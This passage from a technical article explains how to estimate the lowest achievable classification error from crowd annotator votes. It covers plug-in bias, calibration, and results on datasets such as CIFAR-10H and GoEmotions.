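The exact class probabilities are unknown for real data, so the usual substitute is the share of annotators who chose each class. Using these shares in the formula gives the plug-in estimate, which is too low on average when few people vote. Suppose one of two classes has true probability 0.6 and three people vote. They all agree with probability 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 0.28, and the smaller share is then 0. Otherwise it is 1/3. The expected estimate is 0.72 × 1/3 = 0.24, but the true value is 0.40.

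| Votes per input | Expected estimate, true value 0.10 | Expected estimate, true value 0.40 | Expected estimate, true value 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.090 | 0.240 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.098 | 0.298 | 0.313 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.353 | 0.377 |
| 50 | 0.100 | 0.395 | 0.444 |

The plug-in estimate is biased because it uses the same votes twice, first to decide which class is less likely and then to estimate how likely that class is. Ishida and colleagues prove that the bias disappears if we know the more probable class for each input, since the share of votes against that class is correct on average. This works even with one vote per input. But knowing the more probable class for every input requires the Bayes classifier.

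Splitting the votes avoids using the same ones to choose the class and to test the choice, but it makes the estimate too high. If three votes choose the class and a fourth tests it, the expected error at a true probability of 0.6 is 0.648 × 0.4 + 0.352 × 0.6 = 0.47. The two methods together place the Bayes error in this case between 0.24 and 0.47.

Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, prove that the plug-in estimate is, on average, never higher than the true Bayes error. For an input with probability p and m votes, the average shortfall is at most p(1 − p)/(m|2p − 1|), and never more than about 1.25/√m. So as votes are added, it shrinks quickly on clear inputs and slowly on near-ties.

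For CIFAR-10 sorted into animals and vehicles, with about 50 votes per image, the new upper bound on the bias is 0.00276. The original bound was 0.557, which is more than any two-class Bayes error. The new bound assumes that the Bayes error is at most 0.0005, the test error of a strong network. However, that network was tested against CIFAR-10's original labels, not the votes. If the Bayes error for predicting a vote is as high as 0.005, the same formula gives a bound of about 0.0095.

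### Estimates for image datasets

CIFAR-10H contains about 50 votes for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Ishida and colleagues collected a similar set, Fashion-MNIST-H, with about 67 votes for each test image of clothing. *Demystifying the Optimal Performance of Multi-Class Classification* (Jeong, Cardone and Dytso, 2023) extends the estimator to any number of classes by averaging 1 minus the largest class probability. The table gives the paper's estimates, including some with the ten classes merged into two or three groups.

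| Dataset | 2 classes | 3 classes | 10 classes | Best classifier's error, 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.0050 | 0.0177 | 0.0456 | 0.005 |
| Fashion-MNIST-H | 0.0348 | 0.0932 | 0.2825 | 0.0309 |

With ten classes, both estimates are about nine times the error of the best classifier. No classifier can beat the Bayes error except by chance, so either the classifiers benefited from the test set or the estimates do not apply to the labels used for testing. Jeong and colleagues suggest that years of tuning on the same test images led to overfitting, which made the error look too low. They also suspect annotator mistakes.

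Ishida and colleagues had already found this problem with two classes. They grouped the CIFAR-10 classes into two in four different ways, and each time a Vision Transformer (a type of image network) had a lower error than the estimated Bayes error. To check for overfitting, they tested the network on a version of the test set without near-duplicates of training images and on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set. Its error rose slightly on the first and much more on the second but stayed below the estimate, so overfitting alone could not explain the result.

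Their explanation is that the two sets of labels came from different procedures. The makers of CIFAR-10 searched for images by class name, shrank them to 32 × 32 pixels and then asked people to remove mislabeled ones. The CIFAR-10H annotators saw only the small images and had to choose among ten classes, which is harder and produces more disagreement.

Ishida and colleagues then drew new test labels at random from the votes. The network's error on these labels was about equal to the estimate or slightly above it, and they concluded that the network had reached or nearly reached the Bayes error for CIFAR-10H. This outcome was almost guaranteed, because a prediction that matches the majority has an expected error equal to the minority share of votes, and any other prediction has a higher one. The result means that the network nearly always agreed with most annotators, but it cannot show whether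 the network overfit.

On Fashion-MNIST-H, a smaller network had an error of 3.85% against labels drawn in this way, compared with an estimate of 3.48%.

### When votes do not follow the posterior

A class's vote share estimates the probability that a random annotator shown the same image would choose that class. The Bayes error computed from vote shares is therefore the lowest achievable error in predicting one annotator's vote. It can be too high or too low for test labels that were produced in another way. The DINOv3 result mentioned earlier suggests a Bayes error of at most about 0.4% for the original CIFAR-10 labels, less than a tenth of the 4.56% computed from votes. The small images evidently contain information that networks use and people miss.

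Careless answers also raise the estimate. By the earlier formula for label flips, if annotators press the wrong button 2% of the time, a two-class Bayes error of 0.005 becomes 0.02 + 0.96 × 0.005 ≈ 0.025. More votes do not help, because the vote shares converge to the wrong probabilities. A bias shared by all annotators can lower the estimate. If they all mistake one kind of wolf for a dog, images that look like that wolf get unanimous "dog" votes and add nothing to the estimate, even if half of them show wolves.

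Ratings can give a misleading estimate when they are not probabilities. Jeong and colleagues also analysed MovieLens, a collection of film ratings from 0.5 to 5 stars, and estimated an error of about 0.31 for predicting whether a user likes a film. They rescaled each rating to lie between 0 and 1 and treated it as a probability. If every user gave a film 3.5 stars, its rescaled rating would be 0.67 and the film would contribute an error of 0.33, even though the users agree.

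*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) tests the premise directly by comparing a crowd's votes with the average judgement of three experts, who rated how likely randomly chosen objects were to belong to a given class. The experts rated objects that the crowd found clear at about 0.75 to 0.85, ambiguous ones at 0.4 to 0.5, and wrongly labelled ones at 0.15 to 0.3. The crowd and the experts broadly agree, but these ranges are too wide to confirm an estimated Bayes error of 0.005. The experts may also share the crowd's biases.

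### Correcting distorted probabilities

Ushio and colleagues correct distorted probabilities with isotonic calibration, which needs one label per input from the distribution of interest. The method sorts the inputs by their reported probability and replaces the probabilities with the non-decreasing sequence that best fits the labels in squared error. For example, if the reported probabilities are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and the labels are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, the calibrated values are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, and the estimated Bayes error falls from 0.30 to 0.17.

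If the reported probabilities rank the inputs correctly, the estimate converges to the Bayes error at a rate of order n^(−1/3) for n inputs. Calibration alone, meaning that reported probabilities match observed frequencies, is not enough. For two equally common classes that never overlap, reporting 0.5 for every input is perfectly calibrated but gives an estimate of 0.5, although the Bayes error is 0. In simulations without added voting noise, isotonic calibration still worked well when fewer than 2.5% of pairs of inputs were in the wrong order.

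On CIFAR-10, calibrating the vote shares against the original labels removed most of the overestimate. To compare calibration methods without knowing the Bayes error, Ushio and colleagues used FeeBee, which adds known amounts of label noise and checks whether the estimates rise by the right amount. Averaged over all noise levels, the estimates fell outside the allowed range by 0.0031 with isotonic calibration, 0.0028 with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, and 0.024 with beta calibration. The network's error is only 0.0005, so even the best of these methods is too imprecise to show whether the network has reached the Bayes error.

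Calibration also allows the use of scores that are not probabilities. Ishida and colleagues converted reviewers' scores for papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, into acceptance probabilities. The estimated Bayes error ranged from 6.8% for 2017 to 9.6% for 2022. The labels are the conference's decisions, not the quality of the papers, although Ushio and colleagues describe the estimated quantity as the chance that an ideal reviewer rejects a good paper or accepts a bad one. If the conference accepted exactly the papers above a fixed score, the estimate would be zero, even if the scores were a poor guide to quality.

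### Emotion labels

Calibration does little about the shortage of votes, which is severe for emotion labels. GoEmotions contains about 58,000 short texts, with an average of 3.4 annotators per text choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) estimates the lowest achievable error for these labels. Because a text can have several emotions, the main calculation treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question.

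Inoshita's empirical Bayes correction first uses the votes on all texts to estimate how the probability p of a label varies from text to text. It then combines this distribution with the votes on each text and takes the expected value of min(p, 1 − p). The result depends heavily on the estimated distribution. Suppose all three annotators say a text does not express grief. The plug-in estimate counts this text as 0. If all values of p were equally likely beforehand, the expected value would be 0.19. With a beta distribution that fits a rare emotion (parameters 0.1 and 9.9, mean 0.01), it would be about 0.008.

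The estimated lower bound on any classifier's error, averaged over all 28 labels, was 0.0369. The plug-in estimate was 0.0274. An alternative called NSB, which starts by assuming that all levels of uncertainty are about equally likely, gave 0.1120. Inoshita also tried a simplified isotonic calibration, which hardly changed the vote shares and again gave 0.0274.

The lower bound ranged from 0.0033 for grief to 0.218 for neutral. Grief's bound is low because the label is rare, not because grief is easy to recognise. Annotators chose it only about 0.3% of the time, so a classifier that never predicts it is wrong in only about 0.3% of cases. They chose neutral 26.2% of the time, so never predicting it gives an error of 0.262, and even the best classifier could reduce that to no lower than about 0.218.

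Collecting more texts with three votes each cannot remove the estimate's dependence on assumptions. Suppose every input in one dataset has class probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, with each class the more likely one for half the inputs. In another dataset, a quarter of the inputs have a certain label, split evenly between the classes, and the rest are equally likely to belong to either class. The Bayes errors are 0.25 and 0.375. Yet in both datasets, three voters are expected to agree on 43.75% of inputs and split two to one on the rest, equally often in each direction. Three votes per input therefore cannot distinguish the datasets, however many inputs there are, and the plug-in estimate is 0.1875 for both. With a fourth vote per input, the expected vote counts would differ.

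Inoshita also simulated data with seven classes and a true Bayes error of 0.261. The table shows the average bias of each estimate.

| Estimate | 3 votes per text | 5 votes per text |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | −0.072 | −0.044 |
| Empirical Bayes | +0.001 | +0.003 |
| NSB | +0.064 | +0.040 |

In 100 simulations, none of the 95% confidence intervals around the plug-in or NSB estimates contained the true value, because such intervals reflect random variation but not bias. Empirical Bayes did much better, but the simulated data came from the family of distributions it assumes, which real emotion labels may not follow.

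On GoEmotions with the emotions merged into seven classes, the plug-in estimate of the Bayes error was 0.258 and the NSB estimate 0.391. A representative classifier had an error of 0.388 when tested on labels from annotators whose votes were not used for the estimates. The classifier therefore has a lot of room for improvement according to the plug-in estimate and none according to the NSB estimate. Inoshita also tried to remove careless answers by assuming that each annotator sometimes answers at random. With this correction, the unavoidable share of the error was 38% using the plug-in estimate, while other combinations of estimator and noise correction gave up to 103%.

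With the empirical Bayes estimate held fixed, the estimated share of error that is unavoidable still varied from 73% to 101% across five classifiers because their error rates differed. Inoshita firmly concludes only that at least about 33% of the representative classifier's error is unavoidable. This estimate is conservative because, with so few votes, the noise correction also removes some real ambiguity.

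### When a model's error falls below the estimate

A network's test error can fall slightly below the true Bayes error by chance, since even the Bayes classifier's test error does so on about half of all test sets. Chance cannot explain the gap on CIFAR-10 with the images grouped into animals and vehicles, where a Bayes error of 0.005 would mean about 50 mistakes on 10,000 images and the network's error of 0.0005 means only 5.

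The next thing to check is how the test labels were made, because a good classifier's error can fall far below the estimate when the labels contain less noise than single votes. Test sets often use the majority vote as the label, while the estimate is the lowest error in predicting a single vote. At an input with a true probability of 0.6, the lowest error is 0.40 for a single vote, 0.35 for the majority of three votes, and close to zero for the majority of very many votes.

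If the labels do match, the model may have seen the test labels during training. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* mentions recent work that uses estimates of the best possible performance to detect this. A fresh test set helps to separate the explanations, because memorised answers don't help the model there. Inoshita treats any error clearly below the estimate as a warning of leaked labels, mismatched test labels or a faulty estimate, and never as evidence of superhuman performance. On GoEmotions, the error fell below only the higher estimates, by 0.001 to 0.013.

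A contaminated model can still have an error above the estimated Bayes error. If every input has a true probability of 0.6 and three people vote on each, the plug-in estimate is 0.24. A model with an error of 0.30 on single-vote labels would be above this estimate, although no model can get below 0.40 on a large test set without access to the labels.
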